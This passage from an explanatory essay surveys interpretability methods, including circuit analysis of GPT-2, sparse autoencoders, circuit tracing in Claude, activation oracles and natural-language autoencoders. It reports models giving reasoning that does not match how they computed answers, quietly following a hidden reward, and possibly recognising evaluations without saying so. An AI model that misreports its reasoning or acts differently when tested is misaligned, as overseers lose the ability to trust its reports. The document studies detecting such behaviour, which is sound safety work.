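The researchers worked backward from the output. Using path patching, they found three heads in the late layers that directly raised the score of the right name. On average, these heads gave 0.59 of their attention to that name's position. To check whether they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. The name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads the Name Mover Heads. They then looked for the heads that determine where the Name Movers attend, and for the heads that those depend on. The steps below are in the order in which the model runs them.

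1. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction Heads get the same information by a longer route. Previous Token Heads have already marked the word "went" as coming after "John", and the Induction Heads match this mark when the name appears again.
2. At the final word, "to", S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for subject) collect this information from the second "John" and pass it to the Name Movers, which then attend less to "John".
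3. The Name Mover Heads, also at "to", attend to the remaining name and copy "Mary" to the output.

Wang and colleagues also tested what kind of information step 1 produces. When they patched in its outputs from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position, D fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. This suggests that step 1 mostly passes on the position of "John" and very little about the name itself, which would be difficult to guess from the model's answers.

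The last two classes of heads in the circuit are Negative Name Mover Heads and Backup Name Mover Heads. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the name they attend to, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. The researchers discovered the Backup Name Mover Heads when they ablated all three Name Movers and D fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. Someone relying on that ablation alone would have concluded that the Name Movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network.

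The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues tested it in three ways. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and F the average logit difference. M∖K and C∖K are M and C with a set of heads K ablated.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
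- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit there should be some set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit alone achieved 87% of the model's performance. Completeness is also needed because a model may contain redundant circuits. If it has two identical circuits and either is enough for the task, an account of only one passes the faithfulness test. Ablating that circuit reveals the omission, because the full model can still do the task when the described circuit no longer can.

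There are too many sets of heads K to test them all. The completeness gap was small when the researchers chose K at random or removed one whole class of heads. When they searched for the worst set, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the strict completeness test. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1%. A simpler circuit without the Backup and Negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, so a circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be incomplete.

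The account did predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. In one such prompt, John and Mary go to the store, an extra sentence mentions that Mary enjoyed the day, and then John gives someone a bottle of milk. On prompts like this, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing about the circuit.

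### More concepts than neurons

The GPT-2 account explains the attention heads but not the MLPs, although the model can't do the task at all when every MLP after the first is ablated. Researchers had long considered MLP neurons unpromising to study because many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

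The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept to a combination of them. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this hypothesis about how the network stores concepts from polysemanticity, which is an observation about neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates superposition with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Four neurons give 6 pairs, and 10,000 give almost 50 million. But if all four neurons fire, the active concepts could be those of pairs 1–2 and 3–4, 1–3 and 2–4, or 1–4 and 2–3, so the scheme works only if few concepts are active at a time.

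Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this packing. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes an activation x from the model and computes a much longer list of feature values f₁, …, fₘ, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions d₁, …, dₘ:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

where c is a constant. In the basic version, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

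with all feature values at or above zero. The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation and the second penalizes using many features at once. Afterwards people or language models read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "legal language".

A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds an activation exactly. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made it predict text as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called them valuable and presented a new variant.

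### How Claude adds 36 and 59

To trace a computation, researchers need to know how features in one layer produce features in the next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues study this using a replacement model, which substitutes a transcoder for the original model's MLPs. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to imitate what the MLPs do to their input rather than to reconstruct an activation. For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how much each one contributes to later features and to the output. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they check the main findings by changing features in the original model.

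*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the 36 + 59 example, one path combines approximate values, such as something near 40 and something near 60, to estimate a total of about 92. The exact path supplies the final 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give that answer.

Any estimate between 90 and 100 would have given the same answer, so the rough path can be off by almost 5 without causing a mistake. The model also doesn't need to carry, because the estimate rules out 85, the result of adding the digits without carrying.

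Claude's statement that it had carried the 1 was therefore plausible but didn't describe how it had computed the answer. Models do sometimes describe their methods accurately. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the square root of 0.64, it wrote out its steps, and they found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When they gave it a hard problem with a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward from the hint to produce steps that would lead to that answer. Someone reading only the written steps could easily believe that both sets showed how Claude had reached its answer.

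Arithmetic in other models has also turned out to depend on a small number of parts. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that perform base-10 addition. The model uses the same neurons for plain sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours.

Tracing can also explain when a model will fail. Anthropic found a circuit in Claude that is on by default and makes it respond that it lacks the information to answer. Features for familiar names inhibit this circuit, so Claude answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines to answer about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, Claude answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same error can happen without intervention if Claude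 recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. This explanation is more useful than the behavioral description "Claude sometimes invents facts about people" because it specifies when to expect the problem.

These accounts take a lot of work to produce. In 2025, researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuit for a prompt of only tens of words, and Anthropic warned that some of what they saw might be an artifact of their tools.

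### The return to neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that using learned features to explain a model's computation had been largely unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features in its subtitle as "neurons in disguise".

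Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made the broadest case in an essay in October. The essay carries some weight because Cammarata helped discover the circuit that researchers first presented as superposition. In that circuit, an image model seemed to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination. Retraining the old image model with ordinary architectural improvements, but no more neurons or data, made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none.

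Estimates for language models have changed just as much. In 2023, an Anthropic study of a small model gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. On this view, a neuron that seems to have a mixture of unrelated jobs often has a chain of related ones. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata says the percentages are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job.

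In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. The researchers then sorted each neuron's strong activations by the other neurons involved, and found that most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents described each neuron in words, and a judge model given the description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron in its high-activation range with a simulation based on its description undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablating it.

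Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that earlier researchers found neurons confusing partly because they mostly looked at what makes a neuron fire and not at what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases, which its existing automatic description didn't mention.

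The J-lens, introduced by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, identifies which words an internal state makes a model more likely to produce. Shone and Dunlap used it to read what neurons contribute. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Facts were spread over many neurons, as earlier work had reported, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap's companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search and usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

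The strongest reply so far is that larger models of the ordinary, "dense" kind need more neurons per token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's ablation test on 23 open models to measure how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other dense families, by factors between 1.4 and 6.1. Goodfire's test also left untouched a group of neurons that processes every token in its model. Including that group raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%.

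Both sides can be right, since a network may have readable parts but too many for anyone to follow. Circuits for single behaviors, like the one for verb agreement, can be far smaller than the set of neurons a model needs for a token. Other critics question how general the findings are. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) stresses that such results depend on the prompts tested and notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether they hold for closed models. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even the neurons most important for a concept consistently respond to other concepts, although different concepts tend to occupy different ranges of activation. This partly agrees with Tigges and colleagues, who found strong activations the easiest to describe.

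### What a circuit leaves out

Every account so far is incomplete. Wang and colleagues did not explain the MLPs or why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do. Goodfire's figures cover only the strong activations left after the weak ones are removed.

For safety work, a small average error can be misleading because harmful behaviors may be rare. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 per token, and a harmful behavior affects one token in 10,000. If ablating some neurons destroyed this behavior and added 5 to the loss on each of those tokens, the average loss would rise by 0.0005. A 2.9% rise would be 0.058, more than a hundred times as much. A test that tolerates a 2.9% rise could therefore miss the removal of the behavior an auditor is looking for.

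Tigges and colleagues answer in part that the model depends most on a neuron's strongest firings, which are also the ones they can describe best. A rare behavior might well involve strong firings and so survive the ablation, but that has to be checked for each behavior. Anthropic proposes to address the fraction its own method misses by improving the method and perhaps having AI help interpret the results. Wang and colleagues defend narrow studies by comparing them to biologists' work on a single species, which often leads to findings that matter elsewhere.

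### Several circuits for one behavior

More than one circuit may reproduce a behavior perfectly. XOR, for example, is true when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is true. A network could compute it as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". Both algorithms give identical outputs, but one might hope to find out which the network uses by intervening on its parts.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether a network's computation has only one valid explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every possible explanation, and searched for all those that met the field's standards. Several circuits could replicate the same behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Causal tests did not identify a unique explanation either, because several algorithms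 matched the network's internal states under intervention, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined whether circuits in language models use the same parts across examples of a task, and whether those parts are specific to that task. Circuits made of large components used the same parts across examples, but circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task but varied between examples, so an investigator who finds a neuron circuit on one prompt can't assume that it will reappear on another prompt for the same task.

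Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, raise the more basic worry that several interpretability methods, including probes, sparse autoencoders and some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "brain activity" related to human emotions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. At the least, a method should give a clearly better result on a trained network than on a random one.

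There are two main replies to the problem of multiple circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that different circuits need not mean different mechanisms, and connects the variety to the choice of inputs and to how finely researchers evaluate a circuit. Pluralists such as Williams and colleagues would add that several decompositions can each be useful for a different purpose. This is fair as long as the competing accounts predict the same behavior. If two circuits predict the same behavior on every tested prompt but different behavior on an untested one, an auditor is in much the same position as someone choosing between the table program and the carrying program by their sums below 100.

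### Labels on the parts

A circuit diagram is readable because somebody has labeled its parts, and a label such as "fires on legal language" describes the behavior of one small component. Like any behavioral description, the label depends on which texts the investigator sampled, and it can be true but uninformative, as with the neuron whose description omitted "John". *NeuronScope* (2026) points out that using one sentence to describe a neuron with several functions produces a vague generalization that fits none of them well.

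The most direct way to test labels is to substitute them for the parts they describe. *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*, from the research group EleutherAI, reports such a test. The researchers approximated one MLP in a language model with a transcoder, generated an explanation for each transcoder neuron, and had another language model predict every neuron's activation from its explanation and the surrounding text. They then ran the original model with these predictions in place of the real values. The model's loss rose about as much as if they had replaced the transcoder's entire output with zeros. They got a similar result with a sparse autoencoder.

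Goodfire's 73% isn't directly comparable with this finding because the tests differ. EleutherAI replaced a whole layer of the transcoder, so small errors in thousands of predictions could add up, including predictions of activity in neurons that should have been silent. Goodfire measured the damage from single neurons, and only where they fire strongly. The 95% accuracy comes from an even easier test, because a random passage is seldom related to a neuron's topic. The newer descriptions are probably much better, but nobody has yet shown that a model still works when these descriptions replace many of its neurons at once.

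## Putting internal states into words

A third kind of account describes what an activation represents. An investigator reaches it with white-box access, but without tracing how the model computed the representation or what the model uses it for. A label on a single component, taken without the circuit around it, is an account of this kind. If we stop the carrying program halfway through 36 + 59, "the carry is 1" is another. That sentence describes the program's internal state rather than its output, since the table program prints the same 95 without any carry. It also leaves out the comparison that set the carry and the addition that will use it.

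A language model's internal states have no named variables to look up, so researchers usually have a second language model describe them. The second model writes fluent, plausible sentences whether or not they are true. Each method therefore needs a way to tie the text to the activation, and the methods differ mainly in how they do this.

### Labels for single neurons

In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made the procedure cheap enough to label all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at about 4.6 cents each.

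1. The model processes a large collection of chats and web pages, and a program saves the passages on which the neuron is most active.
2. A language model, the explainer, reads 10 to 20 of these passages and proposes a description. It repeats this with different passages to produce a pool of candidates.
3. Another model, the simulator, reads one candidate description and some new passages, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token. The candidate's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.
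4. The program keeps the candidate with the highest score.

For one neuron, the explainer's candidate descriptions included "technical or context-specific words", which scored 0.04, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB", which scored 0.86. Across a sample of neurons, the selected descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people.

The score tests a description only on the passages used for scoring. Of every 25 passages, 20 were those that activated the neuron most and 5 were random. EleutherAI describes a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a simulator that marks every "stop" will still get a high correlation. Five random passages are unlikely to expose the mistake, since few will contain "stop". Choi and colleagues also found that a behavior sometimes depends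 on a neuron's weaker activations, which a description based on its strongest ones might miss.

### Asking questions about an activation

Neuron labels don't directly answer a question like "What is the model unsure about here?" An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer such questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation that the investigator wants to ask about. At an early layer, a program takes the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder and adds the activation v from the other model, rescaled to the same length as h:

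h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle then continues as usual and writes an answer.

The oracle's training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about an instruction given to the model, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. The rest required the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the place the activations came from. The researchers could check these answers against the original text. They can't do this when the question is about something a model represents internally but hasn't written, so the accuracy of the oracle's answer depends on how well its training carries over to such questions.

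Practice at predicting nearby words also gives the oracle a shortcut called text inversion, in which it can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone. To test whether oracles can do more than this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people. They gave a model only the words "My name is" and one of the names, and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favorite food. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, against 5% for an untrained copy, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The prompt did not contain the answers, so the oracles were getting some information from the activation beyond the prompt's text, but most of their answers were wrong.

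In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the released oracles on ordinary reasoning by Qwen 3 32B. About half the answers (49.4%) were too vague to be useful, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". More specific answers were often made up. For a problem about arranging plates, the oracle's answer described the model as considering the letters of the word "BANANA", and for one about ice cubes in a frying pan, the answer mentioned eggs laid by two hens.

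Their most telling test kept the words the same and changed the model's state. They gave Qwen word problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, such as a swimming pool's length and width when the question asked for its area. They then inserted the same neutral phrase, such as "That means we only need to", into Qwen's reasoning on both versions and had the oracle read the activations over that phrase. If the oracle had detected the model's confusion, it should have answered differently for the two versions. But its answer on whether information was missing was the same for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact.

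An oracle may also be able to answer without the activations. On topics that Chinese models censor, an oracle given no activations answered as well as one given them, or better. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study, treats this as a separate confound, because the oracle is a capable language model and may have learned the answer in training.

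Some of these faults come from the training data. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that many of the original training questions were hard to answer from the activations, which taught the oracle to guess. For their replacement set, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The researchers also used activations from five neighboring layers instead of one, trained on text the model had written itself, and made the inserted activation stronger.

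Together these changes raised the score on the researchers' benchmark, where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions raised it the most. The score for avoiding invented detail rose from 69% to 85%, but the score for being specific rose only from 0.076 to 0.205. Bauer and colleagues say the oracles are easier to use but only marginally more capable, and that they still hallucinate often.

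Bauer and colleagues also defend the original oracles, which Jakkli and colleagues had found to be close to chance at detecting sycophancy. They noticed that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, but still give "Yes" a higher score when it is correct than when it is not. On a sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50% but an AUC of 0.83, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. This may not resolve the disagreement, because Jakkli and colleagues had also reported an AUC, of about 0.55 to 0.60.

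An oracle's answer doesn't indicate how reliable it is, but asking repeatedly can help. Bauer and colleagues had an oracle guess a secret word that a model had been trained to hide, and its guesses were right 46.6% of the time. When they accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, they discarded about four-fifths of the cases, but 94.3% of the accepted answers were right. This method can't catch an error the oracle makes every time. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle what answer a model was about to give to a sum, it kept replying 10 or 12, even when the right answer was 138 or −8369.

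*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence. The best was to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each one, so the investigator must already know roughly what to look for. An investigator also cannot infer much from an oracle's failure to mention a concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and examines fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts.

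### Answers that pass through a list of concepts

A reader of an oracle's answer can't see what the answer was based on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, address this by limiting what the answering model receives. Their encoder has 32,768 learned directions, called concepts. For an activation a, it calculates how strongly each concept is present, keeps the 16 strongest, sets the others to zero, and converts the result back into a list of numbers that a language model can read:

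a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

A decoder, a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, receives a′ and a question. The encoder never gets the question, so it can't choose concepts to suit a particular answer. Because the decoder doesn't receive a itself, its answer has to come from the short list or from its own general knowledge.

The encoder and decoder first train together on web text. A program cuts each passage into three stretches of 16 tokens. The model under study reads the first two, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. The encoder therefore learns to keep information that helps predict the text that follows. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about the model's assumptions about its user, such as their job or marital status. Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper, has argued more generally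 for training interpretability tools end to end in this way.

An investigator can compare a surprising answer from the decoder with the concepts behind it, which Huang and colleagues labeled with the same kind of automatic descriptions used for neurons. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's explanations for refusing harmful requests usually cite the user's safety. But when the researchers asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, about half of its answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label mentioning legal or formal contexts.

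Huang and colleagues consider this independent evidence that legal concerns are present in the model. It seems fairly weak, because the same label begins with "tokens like '.'", and such a broad concept might be active on harmless requests too. Their evidence is stronger for Llama's tendency to judge 9.11 larger than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers, and date-related concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. Earlier work had shown that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, and only that intervention shows that the model uses the dates it represents.

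The short list is the easiest version to check, but it also loses information, which sometimes causes the decoder to miss a harmful request. One test used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions, and checked whether the decoder recognized what the model was about to do. For one type of jailbreak, the decoder's success rate more than tripled when it was given the whole activation instead of the list, even though it had never been trained that way.

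### Text that has to rebuild the activation

Oracles and decoders answer questions, so an investigator has to think of the question first, and its wording may suggest an answer. A natural-language autoencoder needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the model under study to work as a pair. The verbalizer (AV) turns an activation h into a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor (AR) reads only z and tries to reproduce h. Training minimizes the average squared error

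L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

and the researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If the verbalizer produced the same text for every activation, the reconstructor's best output would be h̄, and the FVE would be 0. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement instead, because it samples whole words, and a word can't be changed by a small amount. For each activation h, the verbalizer writes several texts, and the reconstructor turns each text z into an activation AR(z). The reward for a text is the negative of its error, −‖h − AR(z)‖², and training makes texts with higher rewards more likely.

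Both models need initial training before this stage, because untrained copies produce nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that Claude's guesses bring unknown biases into the descriptions.

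L does not require the text to be true or even meaningful. Suppose the verbalizer writes that a passage mentions King Jungjong whenever it is about Korea's Joseon dynasty. The reconstructor will learn to treat the king's name as a sign of the dynasty and rebuild the activation well, even though many of the passages never mention him. The two models could even develop a private code. In some early runs without the practice stage, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

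Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes would break a code that depended on exact wording, but the FVE fell only slightly. They also found that the descriptions generally agreed with the features a sparse autoencoder identified but were often more specific.

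False statements were a bigger problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted checkable claims from the descriptions and compared them with the original texts. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed about the same through training even as reconstruction improved. Descriptions were more often right about a text's theme than about names or quotations, and false details were usually related to the real subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

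The reconstructor can serve as a rough check. On average, deleting a true claim from a description made the reconstruction less accurate than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to test individual claims. All of these checks also concern claims about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Claims about what the model suspects or intends might be more reliable than these, or less.

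The researchers tested a few such claims by intervening on the model. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time.

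In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt showed a reward for even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference at a single token, which made odd answers more common than a random change did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so this is better evidence that the description had captured something that affects the model's choice. However, the behavior was fragile and did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

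Descriptions can also be incomplete. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained, which could include a rare but important signal. FVE is also a poor guide to how informative a description is. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained known information, although differences between the models make the comparison uncertain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor.

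Available compute limits how much anyone can check. Reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, and describing each activation takes about 500 tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Words from the middle layers

The J-lens, from Gurnee and colleagues, avoids invented sentences by not using a second model to write them. It multiplies an activation by a fixed matrix and returns a ranked list of words. The matrix comes from measuring how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t changes the last layer at that position and later ones. Averaging these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts gives

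J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

The lens turns J_ℓh into word scores using the same step the model applies to its last layer. An older method, the logit lens, applies this step directly to the middle layers without the matrix, which works less well in earlier layers. The averaging matters because an activation's effect in one prompt depends on how the model uses it there. The average shows which words the activation tends to make the model output across many contexts, even if the model outputs none of them in the current one.

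In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout showed "nine" in some middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such contents to the thoughts a person can report, rather than to the processing that keeps a person upright.

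Swapping one word for another in the activations that the lens reads can change the model's answer. Researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and name it, and "soccer" appeared in the lens's readout. When they swapped the soccer component of the activation for the rugby one, Sonnet answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's five most likely outputs 88% of the time.

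The lens loses detail. It has one entry per token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It also doesn't show how words relate, so a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't specify that the spider has eight legs. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The part of an activation that the lens can express never accounted for more than 10% of the activation's variance.

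The model can also use information that does not appear in the lens readouts. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to predict the word, it chose an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readouts. When they asked for the part of speech instead, adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the same passage. They conclude that well-practiced processing may bypass what the lens can read, and that a harmful habit might also bypass it if training reinforced the habit enough.

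### Classifying "the model believes this is a test"

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an activation oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The researchers take activations from three depths of the model and compare the oracle's scores for "evaluation" and "deployment." They ask the question with the options in both orders, in case the oracle tends to score the later option higher. Natural-language autoencoders sometimes produce a statement about this belief without being asked for one, even when the model's own text never mentions a test.

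If the statement is true, it goes beyond a behavioral description, because two models could write the same answer when only one of them represents the situation as a test. But it isn't a mechanistic account, because it leaves out what in the prompt led to that representation, which components hold it, and whether any later component uses it, since the representation might not affect the answer.

The word "believes" also needs care, because a model may recognize the format of an exam question without representing that it is being examined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it difficult to design a grader that distinguishes descriptions of a test setting from descriptions of a task's format.

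An intervention like the one with "reward" and "penalty" can also support a causal claim. If weakening the representation changes the answer, the representation affected the answer. As with changing a phrase in a prompt, this doesn't show the steps in between.

Another of Anthropic's cases shows what the steps would look like. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum and a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's descriptions supplied the hypothesis that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph then traced a route from an internal state to the answer. It showed that features for "ends in 91", computed while the model read the question, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

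In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, which is still in progress, Hao proposes to put this kind of step into words too, using a variant of the natural-language autoencoder that describes what happens between an earlier layer and a later one. For now, knowing what an activation represents does not necessarily help predict what the model will do. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that AI agents with activation-reading tools predicted the effects of changing a prompt no better than agents that only read the transcript.

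## Predicting behavior on new inputs and estimating rare failures

Safety researchers want an account of a model to help them predict what it will do, but activation-reading tools gave no such help in the comparison by Karvonen and colleagues. They measured counterfactual simulatability, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023 as a measure of how well an explanation helps someone predict what a model does when the input changes. Researchers usually don't know the true cause of a model's behavior, so they can't check an explanation against it. Predictions are easier to check because anyone with access to the model can edit the prompt and see what happens.

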